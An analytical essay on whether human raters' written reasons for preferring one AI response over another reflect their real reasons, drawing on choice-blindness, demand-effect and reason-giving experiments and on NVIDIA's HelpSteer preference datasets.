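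### Why unnoticed swaps do not mean wrong labels

Wu argues more broadly that developers train on preferences that people can't recognise as their own. To measure the harm, he trained reward models on the full Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs after reversing a random share of the labels. He used models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). He then used 8,552 pairs he had kept aside to test how often each model gave the higher score to the response the original raters preferred.

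The small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when he reversed 10 per cent of the labels, and by 4.5 points when he reversed 30 per cent. But the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving when he reversed about 16 per cent of the labels for the small model and about 33 per cent for the larger one. A developer who checked only accuracy could therefore miss a lot of damage.

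Wu also tested whether the damaged models could still pick out good responses. For each of 200 prompts, he generated 64 responses, used a reward model to choose the best, and scored that choice with a model trained on the original labels. The reward model trained with half of the labels reversed did no better than random choice, although the scores it gave its own picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. Reversing half of the labels at random leaves no information in them, so this failure is unsurprising. The rising scores are more worrying, because a developer with no undamaged model for comparison would mistake them for progress.

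These results are useful to anyone who already knows that some labels are wrong, but the human experiment provides no estimate of how many are. Participants chose first, and Wu changed only what they saw afterwards, so they could have missed all 200 swaps even if every label was correct. Wu writes that reward models "absorb the resulting label instability", but the swaps did not make any label in the human experiment unstable.

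In the human experiment, 91 per cent is the share of swaps that participants did not report, while the percentages in the reward-model experiment are shares of all labels that were reversed. To estimate the share of wrong labels from the share of missed swaps, a developer would need to know how often a real system reverses a choice. Suppose that a software fault reversed two labels in every hundred and showed raters the reversed choices. If raters missed 91 per cent of these, about 1.8 labels in a hundred would stay wrong, far below the lowest rate that Wu tested.

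Wu also suggests that agreement of 56.1 per cent with the existing labels may mean that many labels are unstable, but two people can disagree about a pair while each has a steady preference. Testing whether labels are unstable requires asking the same person about the same pair twice, which Wu leaves for future work. Johansson and colleagues did this with photographs of faces in 2013. When they had not swapped the photographs, participants chose the same face again 93.3 per cent of the time. The same participants missed most of the swaps, so people can be consistent in their choices and still fail to notice when someone misreports those choices.

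In the swapped pairs, the participants chose their original face again only 56.6 per cent of the time, and only 43.8 per cent of the time when they had not noticed the swap. Some seem to have come to prefer the face they had defended. Their explanations may therefore have been sincere reasons for a new preference that they wrongly believed they had held all along. A swap could also affect a label if the rater judged the same pair again, but in most labelling projects raters see each pair once.

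Developers can learn from Wu's human experiment that requiring a written reason will not reliably catch a mistaken click. A rater who clicks on the wrong text may find something to praise in it and write a reason that agrees with the wrong label. The worker who marked a page about adopting dogs as irrelevant revealed the mistake by copying a passage that contradicted the rating, but someone who has just read that they selected a response is more likely to justify it.

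### What people may know but not report

Johansson and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had not tested awareness thoroughly enough. Some psychologists hold that a researcher may call something unconscious only after the most sensitive available test has failed to detect any awareness of it. Reviewers have since argued that weak tests of awareness are common in research on unconscious influences and have exaggerated the role of unconscious processes. Johansson and colleagues accepted that asking participants after each choice whether the photograph was the right one would probably have exposed more swaps. They had no doubt that most people would have spotted the trick if they had known to look for it, but they wanted to study people who had no reason to be suspicious. Raters at work are in much the same position, so the experiments are relevant to them, but the low detection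 rates partly reflect participants' trust.

People may also detect a swap without saying so. Wu cites a 2025 study in which Grassi and co-workers measured pupil size and found signs that some people who reported nothing had detected the change. He considers this unimportant for training, because a rating website records choices and not pupil size. But it does affect the value of written reasons. If a rater senses that the response shown is not the one they chose and describes it anyway, they are being obliging, and their reason is little evidence of whether they know why they made the choice. Some of the 42 justifications that matched the swapped text may be of this kind.

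Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) challenge this view most directly. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, they repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an expert interviewer helped people describe how they had chosen. They report that people detected the swap in 80 per cent of cases with this help, and put the figure for the original method at about 20 per cent. They agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but argue that people can become aware of this with the right kind of attention.

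Their result makes it hard to maintain that the information is absent after a choice. It is weaker evidence that guided people know their true reasons, because they can recognise the wrong photograph just by remembering the right one. Expert guidance would also be far too expensive for tens of thousands of pairs. Raters usually write alone in an empty box, and their only help in deciding what to write is the project's instructions, which describe a good response.

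## The case that reasons repeat what the task asked for

The instructions for HelpSteer2-Preference include a ranked list of the qualities that make one response better than another. Raters who can't explain why they prefer a text can pick an acceptable reason from that list. If many of them do this, a developer who reads "more accurate" in thousands of rationales may learn only which qualities the instructions listed, rather than why raters preferred those texts.

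### Demand effects and their measured size

Psychologists call it a demand effect when people change what they say or do because of what they think the person in charge wants. In 1962 the psychiatrist Martin Orne gave the name "demand characteristics" to the cues participants use to work out the purpose of an experiment. He had been struck by how much people would do for a researcher. When he asked volunteers to add up numbers on sheet after sheet and tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, he expected them to give up before long, but they tended to carry on for hours.

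*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of how people write with AI tools when a researcher warns them about detection, describes a framework in which participants act as a researcher expects only if they know what the researcher expects, want to go along with it and have a way of doing so. Researchers usually try to hide what they expect. The researcher in this study told volunteers only that it concerned how people use AI writing tools, and asked them afterwards what they thought it was about. Raters already know what the developer expects because the developer has told them in writing what to look for, and the easiest way to comply is to use the same words.

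Some researchers have measured demand effects by telling participants what behaviour they expect. Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth did this in 2018 with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. A hint about the expected behaviour moved people's choices by about 0.13 standard deviations on average, equivalent to a difference of roughly a centimetre in the height of adult men. Asking people outright to behave a certain way, as a favour to the researchers, moved their choices several times as far.

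In 2019 Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five survey experiments from political science with more than 12,000 people, and told some of them what the researchers hoped to find. This made little difference to the results, and even paying people to answer as the researchers expected did not reliably change them. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a survey experiment about automated nuclear weapons, cites this finding to defend asking the same people about several scenarios, which could reveal the researchers' purpose. Raters who judge hundreds of pairs under the same guidelines could similarly work out what the researchers want.

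These results seriously weaken the claim that raters just write what the developer wants to read, but they don't settle the matter. Mummolo and Peterson measured the gap between groups that had read different versions of a survey. If knowing the hypothesis had shifted both groups equally, the gap would have stayed the same. A developer who counts how many rationales mention accuracy needs the overall level, which such a shift would change. Their participants also had to work out which answers would help the researchers, while raters have guidelines that list what the developer wants. Those guidelines resemble the direct request in the 2018 experiments more than the hint.

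The size of the effect probably also depends on the situation. *Can Humans Detect AI?* cites a review of 19 studies that found no single effect of being observed, so an estimate from online surveys is a poor guide to the effect's size in paid annotation.

### Why paid annotation may be different

Raters are supposed to follow the developer's guidelines, whereas a participant in an experiment who tries to please the researcher spoils the data. Developers want raters to put accuracy ahead of a cheerful tone, even if the raters themselves enjoy cheerfulness. A good rater's written reason may therefore reflect the developer's priorities more than the rater's own taste, and so may the choice it explains.

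Raters also have something to lose by looking careless. In the paper on HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report that people could join the original HelpSteer project only after taking a training course and passing trial assignments. Raters at Translated, the vendor for the multilingual part of HelpSteer3, can receive bad reviews and disciplinary action, and the company has a formal process for appealing against both. In their study of literary writing, Chakrabarty and colleagues admitted general readers from Prolific only if researchers had accepted 100 per cent of their previous work. One rejection could cost a reader with that record far more than the fee for the task, so they have good reason to avoid writing anything that looks careless.

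Supervisors can easily spot a careless reason, but they can't tell whether a carefully written one is the rater's real reason. So raters are safest naming a quality from the guidelines and supporting it with a detail from the text. An honest reason such as "I just liked it more" looks as if the rater read neither response.

The HelpSteer3 guidelines left raters almost no room to describe their own reactions. Raters had to avoid vague statements and first-person statements such as "I think that...". They had to begin with a sentence in a fixed form, such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2", and then justify it. These rules make the reasons easier for a program to process, but they also turn a rater's reaction into an impersonal claim about the text. Someone who preferred a note because it made them smile would have to write that it was friendlier or more engaging.

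Vendors may also influence the choices. In most of HelpSteer3, where Scale AI managed the raters, labels cluster around "better", while in the multilingual part they cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. They add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses would have differed less.

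### What Nvidia told its raters

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had raters score each of two responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The raters then compared the responses and justified their preference, so they had just applied the task's five qualities to both texts when they wrote their reasons.

The guidelines for the comparison put four considerations in order:

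1. Instruction following, which mattered most. An itinerary for a five-day surfing trip to Portugal had to cover five days, be in Portugal and include plenty of surfing.
2. Correctness, which included completeness. Raters were to search the internet if they were unsure of a fact.
3. Formatting, such as a table where one would help.
4. Clarity, which included a penalty for unnecessary length.

Raters were asked to prefer the shorter response when two were otherwise tied. They were to choose "slightly better" only if the responses were equally correct and followed instructions equally well.

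The guidelines also contained sample justifications. In one, a rater slightly prefers the longer of two answers about photosynthesis for its style, formatting and "additional facts". In another, a rater prefers an answer about renewable energy because it gives additional information. A rater who wrote that the longer note to the neighbours "gives more information" would be following these samples closely, whatever the rater's actual reason for the choice.

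The HelpSteer2 researchers gave raters almost no instructions on what a justification should contain. They mainly asked raters to refer to the texts as "@Response 1" and "@Response 2". Any repetition of the task in the justifications therefore comes from the instructions on how to choose between responses, which raters may have carried over.

HelpSteer3 gave raters much more material to repeat. Before they compared the responses, they wrote 50 to 250 words on how helpful each one was. They could also tick boxes such as "Key information is missing" and "Contains repetitions". Their preference then had to be consistent with their helpfulness scores. For example, a gap of two points or more could justify "much better". By the time raters wrote their one or two sentences of explanation, they had scored both responses, described the strengths and weaknesses of each and largely committed themselves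 to a winner. Ericsson and Simon warned that people can agree to a suggested answer without consulting their memory, and the tick boxes suggested answers to the raters.

### What the reasons mention

Wang and colleagues used two methods to count which of the five qualities the HelpSteer2 reasons discussed. They searched for words associated with each quality, such as "accurate" and "missing" for correctness. They also had a language model answer yes or no to whether each reason discussed each quality. The HelpSteer3 paper repeats the word search on both datasets with the same word list.

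| Quality | HelpSteer2: word search, 2024 | HelpSteer2: word search, 2025 | HelpSteer2: language model | HelpSteer3: word search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 39.2% | 77.5% | 16.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 67.7% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 66.5% | 30.3% | 49.5% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 46.5% | 23.6% | 31.2% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 9.2% |

The 2024 and 2025 word searches of HelpSteer2 can't be reconciled. The 2024 search covered one reason per pair and the 2025 search seems to have covered them all, but that can't explain why mentions of correctness rose from 12.9 to 67.7 per cent. The 2024 figures look too low, because reasons in HelpSteer2 average about 100 words and the search list for correctness contains words as common as "correct", "information" and "missing". The 2024 figure for complexity was 0.6 per cent, which led the researchers to think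 it barely mattered, but the 2025 figure is almost 30 times as high.

Neither method is precise. A word search counts "list" as a sign of coherence even if the rater only noted that the user had asked for a list. The language model had to decide whether a reason discussed "the helpfulness or understanding" of the responses, and almost any comparison does. The length of the reasons also affects the counts. HelpSteer3 limited reasons to a sentence or two, and they were less than half as long as those in HelpSteer2. Every quality appeared less often in the shorter reasons, although there is no evidence that raters cared less about accuracy.

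The researchers also had the language model check the reasons for two dozen other factors, most of them outside the five qualities. It classified 63.7 per cent of the reasons as discussing how informative a response was, 38 per cent how well written it was and 36.7 per cent how relevant it was. Style, such as being friendly, polite, funny or engaging, came up in only 5.9 per cent. Sycophantic factors, such as agreeing with the user's opinions, came up in 1.4 per cent, although earlier research had found that they influence people's choices.

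Wang and colleagues had told raters to concentrate on substance, and they take these low figures as a sign that the guidance worked. Raters may have ignored style and flattery when they chose. But style and flattery may also have influenced them as much as ever, and they may have left both out of their reasons because they knew that neither was supposed to count.

Searching for listed factors also misses influences that nobody thought to list. In HelpSteer2, raters preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that better models may have produced more of the second responses, or that raters favoured the response they read last. If raters did favour the last response, they are unlikely to have given its position as a reason, just as the shoppers who chose the right-hand stockings were unlikely to.

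### Telling repetition from real use

Suppose two raters compare the notes to the neighbours under guidelines that put completeness first. One checks both notes for the dates, the hours and a phone number, and chooses A because B has no number. The other prefers A for its plain look, then remembers that completeness matters and notices the phone number. Both write "A is better because it is more complete". Only the first used completeness to decide, but counting how often raters mention it would not show the difference.

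Raters did not simply recite the five qualities they had just scored. If they had, complexity would come up about as often as correctness, but the language model found complexity in 8 per cent of reasons and correctness in 61.4 per cent. Complexity is also the only one of the five that is missing from the HelpSteer2 guidelines for choosing between responses. The reasons therefore resemble those guidelines more than the list of scores, as would be expected whether raters had repeated the guidelines or followed them.

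The reasons also seem to depend at least partly on how the responses differ. Raters seldom wrote about coherence in the 2024 count, and the researchers suggest this is because most HelpSteer2 responses were highly coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4. Raters also sometimes give details that no guideline could have supplied. In one of Nvidia's sample justifications, the rater points out that a response labelled its items with capital letters when the user had asked for lower case. This shows that the rater read the response, but not that the detail decided the choice.

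The obvious way to separate repetition from real use is to give different instructions to different raters, at random, and show them the same pairs. Suppose that one text in each pair is more accurate and the other is warmer in tone. One group gets no criteria. Another reads, before choosing, that accuracy comes first. A third chooses without any criteria and reads the same instruction only when the time comes to explain. In an invented set of results, the groups might look like this:

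| Group | Chose the more accurate text | Reasons mentioning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 50% | 20% |
| Criteria before the choice | 75% | 60% |
| Criteria only before the explanation | 50% | 60% |

The raters who saw the criteria before choosing picked the accurate text more often, so the instruction affected their judgment. Those who saw the criteria after choosing could not have used them to choose, yet they mentioned accuracy three times as often as raters who never saw them. A developer with only the middle row could not tell how much of the 60 per cent came from the wording of the task. The extra mentions in the last row need not all be false, because the instruction might have reminded some raters of an error they had noticed and weighed but would not otherwise have mentioned.

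The closest thing to a clean test in Nvidia's data comes from the raters of computer code, who received extra instructions to check whether the code had enough comments and followed established style. Words about length appeared in 38 per cent of their reasons, compared with 31.3 per cent for general prompts. Words about complexity appeared in 12.5 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute both differences to the extra instructions. They may be right, but these raters also had software experience and judged different, longer texts. Even if the instructions were responsible, they could have changed which responses the raters chose, how they explained their choices, or both.

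Some evidence also suggests that raters don't only repeat what they read. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, length should usually not directly affect the ranking except to break a tie, yet almost a third of the reasons contain a word about length or detail. Some of those words, such as "thorough" and "comprehensive", may refer to completeness, which raters were supposed to consider. Others, such as "concise", may come from the rule about ties. Finding out how many raters went against the instructions would require reading the reasons.

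### Reasons that developers remove

Reasons in a dataset may agree with its labels because of earlier filtering. Wang and colleagues found that 7.6 per cent of the reasons in HelpSteer2 did not state which response was better, and dropped them because other uses of the data need a standard format. Some of these raters had listed the strengths and weaknesses of each response without reaching a verdict. Others had to pick a winner because the form did not allow a tie, but wrote that the two were equally good, so their reasons may be among the most candid in the dataset.

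The researchers then prepared a smaller set of 6,618 reasons, out of 24,698, with one reason per pair picked at random from the raters whose preference matched the overall one. This set suits developers who need a typical explanation for each label, for example to train a reward model on explanations, but it leaves out everyone who disagreed. The 2024 word search and the language model's classification both covered only this set. The figure of 1.4 per cent for sycophantic factors therefore excludes any rater whom flattery persuaded to choose differently from the majority.

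Filtering had removed some of the disagreement from even the larger set. Each pair had three to five raters, but the set contains an average of 2.71 reasons per pair. Agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect, was 0.489 in the raw judgments and 0.843 after much the same filtering that Nvidia later used on HelpSteer3. Dropping pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.878. These steps are sensible for training on clear cases, but the 0.878 describes only the pairs and judgments that were kept.

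Chakrabarty and colleagues used reasons to screen raters. They asked for two or three sentences with evidence from the text, and flagged raters for possible exclusion if their reasons were generic, off topic or at odds with their choice. This is a reasonable way to catch people who click at random, but a reason can also contradict a choice because the rater clicked on the wrong text, or because writing the explanation changed their mind. If 100 of 1,000 reasons contradict their labels and a researcher removes them all, anyone who receives only the remaining 900 will find 100 per cent agreement, although the raters' original agreement was 90 per cent.

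HelpSteer3 required every reason to open by restating the rater's preference, so a reason could contradict the label only if the rater filled in that sentence wrongly. Checking that reasons match labels can still catch these mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the explanation is true.

### Reasons that a chatbot wrote

A rater in a hurry can paste both texts and the guidelines into a chatbot and ask for two sentences on why B is better. The answer will probably mention the right criteria, avoid the first person and contain no spelling mistakes, as the HelpSteer3 guidelines require. It will also support the response the rater marked. The reason is then unconnected to the rater's own judgment, though the label may still reflect it.

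In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33 to 46 per cent of them had used a language model. In a follow-up that year, they roughly halved the rate by asking workers not to use one and making it harder to copy text. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported in 2025 that 34 per cent of participants from an online research platform said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions.

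None of these figures covers the reasons raters give for a preference. Writing a sentence about two texts takes less effort than summarising an abstract, so raters may have less to gain from a chatbot. But a rater writes hundreds of these sentences, and when a task asks for 50 to 250 words on each response, it is closer to the kind of work people give to a chatbot.

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran all their raters' reasons through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, and excluded raters who had used a language model. On the study's literary excerpts, which were up to 450 words long, Pangram identified 97 per cent of those that ordinary chatbots had written from a prompt and flagged none of the human-written ones. It identified only 3 per cent of the excerpts written by models that the researchers had trained on a particular author's books.

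Raters are much more likely to use an ordinary chatbot than to train their own model, so the 97 per cent is the more relevant figure. But a reason of two or three sentences gives a detector far less text to analyse than a page of fiction, and Chakrabarty and colleagues' figures do not cover texts that short. A rater can also put a chatbot's answer in their own words, leaving few signs that a program could detect.

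Nvidia prohibited the use of language models. Wang and colleagues report that both vendors took several measures to prevent it, but they don't describe the measures or estimate how well they worked. Raters had web access while they wrote, since they could use a search engine to check facts. Blocking paste, as Wu did in his swapped-text experiment, slows copying but can't stop someone from retyping a sentence from another screen.

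Raters can also give their reasons aloud. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected 90,000 judgments of language models in ten Indian languages from workers using a smartphone app, which recorded them explaining their choice whenever they compared two responses. Someone could still read out a chatbot's answer, but a listener might notice, and doing so several hundred times is harder than pasting. Speaking also removes one reason to use a chatbot, which is discomfort with writing long explanations. But the workers had received training and written criteria, like other raters, and could repeat them aloud as easily as in writing.

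## How asking for a reason can change the choice

If a rater chooses before thinking of a reason, making one up afterward doesn't change the label. But raters soon learn that they must explain every choice, and some may choose differently as a result. Psychologists call this reactivity, meaning that measuring something changes it. If this happens often, the reward model learns from the altered labels even if nobody reads the reasons.

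Timothy Wilson, who wrote *Telling More Than We Can Know* with Nisbett, later studied how this might happen. Suppose someone likes a Monet painting and a friend asks why. The easiest things to say may be that haystacks are a dull subject and that some of the colours are unpleasant. Wilson thought that people then adopt the opinion their reasons imply, at least for a while, and like the painting less. Often people find reasons that suit their first reaction and keep their opinion, but their choice changes when the qualities that are easiest to name favour the other option.

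### Jams, courses and posters

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained experts had already ranked. Half the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the other half wrote about how they had chosen their university major. Everyone then rated the jams. Ben Newell and David Shanks describe the results in *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from their book in the MIT Press Reader. The correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' rankings was 0.55 for those who had written about their majors and 0.11 for those who had written about the jams.

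Newell and Shanks doubt that the students went wrong by thinking too much. Most of them tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they had to explain the tastes from memory. Five students in an early version wrote about each jam straight after tasting it, and they agreed with the experts more closely, but five people are too few to settle the question. If memory was the problem, the effect should be weaker for raters who have both texts on the screen. The students' ratings also closely followed the reasons they had just written. Wilson's theory predicts this, but the students may have wanted to look consistent.

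In Wilson and Schooler's second experiment, 243 students read about nine psychology courses they could take. Some wrote reasons for wanting or not wanting each course. Others rated every piece of information by how much it made them want to take the course. Both groups' choices agreed less with the opinions of students who had already taken the courses than did the choices of students who only read the information. According to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, an online summary of the paper, the effect was weaker for those who wrote reasons than for those who rated everything.

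Raters for HelpSteer2-Preference scored each response on five qualities before explaining their choice. Wilson and Schooler concluded that judging many attributes makes people see less difference between the options. If this also holds for text, scoring the five qualities first will lead some raters to mark a response as "slightly better" when they would otherwise have marked it as "better".

Neither experiment shows that the changed preferences were worse for the students who held them, since disagreeing with an expert about jam is not a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore asked people how happy they were with their own choices. They showed 43 female students five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a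 Break". About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. All the students then rated the posters and picked one to take home. About 25 days later, a researcher phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and how much they liked it.

| | Wrote about something else | Wrote reasons |
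|---|---|---|
| Average liking of the two art posters (1 to 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average liking of the three humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Took home an art poster | 20 of 21 (95%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Satisfaction weeks later (standard scores, average 0) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

A wish to please the experimenter is unlikely to explain these results. The experimenter told the students that they would not have to hand in their reasons, and later dropped the sheets in a bin. The students put their ratings through a slot in a box and chose their posters alone, from rolls that showed only the blank side. Paid raters lack this privacy, since a supervisor may read what they write.

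Students gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each art poster. People who had not written reasons greatly preferred the art, so what they liked about a Monet seems to have been harder to put into words than what is funny about a poster of a cat on a rope. An assistant judged how favourable each student's reasons were, and these judgements correlated at 0.93 with the student's later ratings.

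The finding about satisfaction is less secure. When the students chose, those who had written reasons liked their posters as much as the others did. Wilson and colleagues think the reasons then faded from memory and the students' usual taste returned. If so, the students who had switched to a humorous poster should have been disappointed. They were the least satisfied, but the researchers reached only six of them. Students who wrote reasons and still took an art poster were also less satisfied than those who took one without writing reasons (−0.10 against 0.23), which the explanation does not predict. Wilson and colleagues said their explanation needed more direct testing.

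### How far to trust these results

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the jam, course or poster experiment, and two of the three had fewer than 50 participants. In the poster experiment, eight students who wrote reasons took a humorous poster, compared with one student who wrote none. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few students, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

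In a related study, the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis reported that 60 per cent of people who solved puzzles before choosing a car picked the best one, compared with 25 per cent of people who spent the time thinking about the choice. In the MIT Press Reader extract, Newell and Shanks describe a later experiment with almost 400 people, in which about 60 per cent chose the best option however they had spent the time. This undermines the idea that the unconscious mind decides better, but Wilson argued only that searching for reasons can draw attention to the wrong qualities.

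Schooler had also reported that people who describe a face in words become worse at recognising it. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated that experiment in many laboratories and found the same effect, though it was smaller than in the original study. Schooler (2014) called the effect "sometimes difficult to replicate". The face experiment tests memory, not preference, so it supports the jam study only indirectly.

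### Choosing the option that is easiest to defend

Itamar Simonson, who studied consumer choice, offered a different account in 1989. He argued that when people are unsure what they want, they pick the option with the best reasons behind it. A shopper who can't decide between a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one may find the choice easier if the shop adds a third that costs even more. The middle camera is then a compromise, which is easy to defend. Simonson found that options gained buyers when they became the middle one. The effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others.

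Simonson's participants chose while expecting to give a reason, whereas Wilson's wrote theirs before choosing. Many rating websites ask for the choice first and the reason second, but this does little to keep the reason from affecting the choice if raters know they will have to give one. Raters can also go back and change their choice when they find they have nothing to say in its favour. HelpSteer3 is closer to Wilson's experiments, because its raters wrote up to 250 words about each response before comparing the two.

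The compromise effect requires a middle option, so it can't occur when raters compare only two texts. It could occur on PRISM, where people scored up to four answers side by side. The idea behind the effect, reason-based choice, is also hard to prove wrong. In a review of the subject, Simonson and two co-authors admitted that almost anything can count as a reason, so people can rationalise any decision afterwards.

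### What this predicts for prose

Suppose a rater is comparing two letters of condolence. The first is three plain sentences that sound like a friend talking. The second is longer and neatly organised, and it offers help with shopping and childcare. The rater prefers the first letter but has to give a reason of at least ten words. "It sounds right" looks lazy, while "Response 2 offers practical help and is better organised than Response 1" is specific and true, so the rater chooses the second letter.

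If many raters do this, requiring reasons will shift choices towards qualities that anyone can point to, such as correctness, completeness, structure and detail. Rhythm, voice, restraint and humour will count for less, because most people can feel them but few can describe them. Guidelines that supply words only for the first kind of quality make the imbalance worse. Checking for contradictions between reasons and labels won't reveal this bias, because the two will agree.

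Wilson and colleagues expected the effect to depend on the object. There are only a few plausible reasons for liking a can opener, and they are probably the real ones, so explaining the choice should do little harm. Judging a text with a wrong date is similar, but a preference between letters of condolence is harder to explain, like a preference for a Monet. When raters feel that one text is better and can easily name why, their reason will agree with their first reaction and the label will stay the same.

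Giving reasons may also change experts' choices less. Among students who had taken few art courses, writing reasons raised the average rating of the humorous posters from 3.6 to 6.1 and lowered that of the art posters from 7.4 to 5.6. Among those who had taken more, it made little difference. The difference between the two groups was only marginally significant, but an earlier study of political attitudes had found the same pattern. Trained writers have words for rhythm and voice, so giving reasons would probably change their choices less than it would change crowd raters' choices. Requiring reasons could then widen the gap between the two groups' apparent preferences.

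Nobody seems to have tested how asking for a reason affects people's choices between pieces of prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues required a reason from every reader, trained or not, because they thought the factors behind a choice would otherwise remain unclear. They had no group that chose without giving reasons, so they could not measure whether writing the reasons changed the choices. The closest evidence on text comes from the relevance experiments, where workers who had to copy out an excerpt gave different and more accurate ratings. But those experiments test an easier case, because a relevant passage is easier to point to than what makes one piece of prose better than another.

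The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. A researcher would show the same pairs to two randomly assigned groups of raters and require only one group to give reasons. In many of the pairs, one text should be better on a quality that is easy to name and the other on a quality that is hard to name, since both groups will choose a text that is better on both. Raters who give no reason should write something unrelated of similar length, as Wilson's control groups did, so that extra effort can't explain a difference between the groups.

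If raters who aren't asked for a reason split evenly on such pairs, a study would need about 390 judgments in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of ten percentage points at the usual significance threshold. Detecting a shift of five points would take about 1,570 per group. A real study would need more because judgments by the same rater are not independent, but Nvidia collected far more than that for HelpSteer3.

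### Preferences that did not exist before the question

The experiment assumes that raters already have a preference, which giving a reason can disturb. The poster study later became a chapter in *The Construction of Preference*, a book about the idea that people often have no existing preference and form one when asked. In that case, raters base their choice partly on the reason they come up with.

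Ghafouri and colleagues apply this idea to the data used to train models. They place responses on a spectrum by how much they reveal about what a person values. Non-attitudes, at one end, are answers from people who have no opinion but reply anyway to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described these in 1964, after finding that many people gave almost random answers when an interviewer repeated a question months later. Constructed preferences come next, and people build them on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. Genuine preferences, at the other end, stay much the same over time and across different wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues also set aside measurement artefacts, where the task failed, for example because the rater misread it.

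They propose telling these apart by checking whether a rater answers consistently when the same item comes back later, when it is reworded without changing its meaning, when the order changes, and when different items concern the same value. They tried the first check on PRISM and found 44 cases in which one person had given identical answers to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. They sorted these cases by what seemed to have gone wrong.

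| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | Agreement that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

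These percentages are shares of the inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that 57 per cent of PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences partly by asking whether the content gave anyone a reason to care, so a greeting was almost certain to count as a non-attitude. People often scored several answers together, so the same greeting might have scored 100 beside three bad answers and 10 beside three good ones.

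The wider count is also hard to interpret. When the same person scored two near-identical items, the scores differed by 15 points or more in 20 per cent of 683 pairs, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the typical participant's scores differed that much in 56 per cent of that person's pairs. Both figures can be correct if a few people contributed most of the consistent pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The inconsistent half of the annotators had also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so their inconsistency did not cancel out as random noise would.

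This is good evidence that including annotators with unstable answers can change an average, but the consistent annotators were not necessarily right, since someone who gives every prompt a score of 100 is also perfectly consistent. Removing people at random would also flip some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

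The ratings also concern harm, and the raters did not have to compare two pieces of writing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but many choices between two competent paragraphs are much closer. A commentator on Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) called the stocking experiment "a virtual invitation to confabulation", because identical stockings gave shoppers no good reason to prefer any pair. A rater who must write a reason for choosing between two equally good paragraphs, and cannot mark a tie, is in a similar position.

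Written reasons may show that raters interpret a criterion differently, which consistency checks can't detect. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, and their labels will show only that they disagree. If one writes that the answer "has the facts" and the other that it "was kind", a developer can see that they were judging different things, even if those reasons didn't cause their choices.

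### Wording and the rater's state

If people form their preferences when they are asked a question, changing the question should change their answers. PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts with the same meaning in different words, and 16.7 per cent of the annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a more technical version of the same request. With only three pairs, one badly matched pair could account for much of the 16.7 per cent. In a small survey that the researchers ran themselves, about 13 per cent of annotators gave inconsistent answers after minor wording changes.

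The option people favor can also depend on whether they are asked to choose between options or give each one a number. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 finding by Lichtenstein and Slovic that people may choose one option over another and still give the rejected one a higher number. HelpSteer3 required raters' preferences to be consistent with their helpfulness scores, so a rater whose preference and scores disagreed would have had to change one of them.

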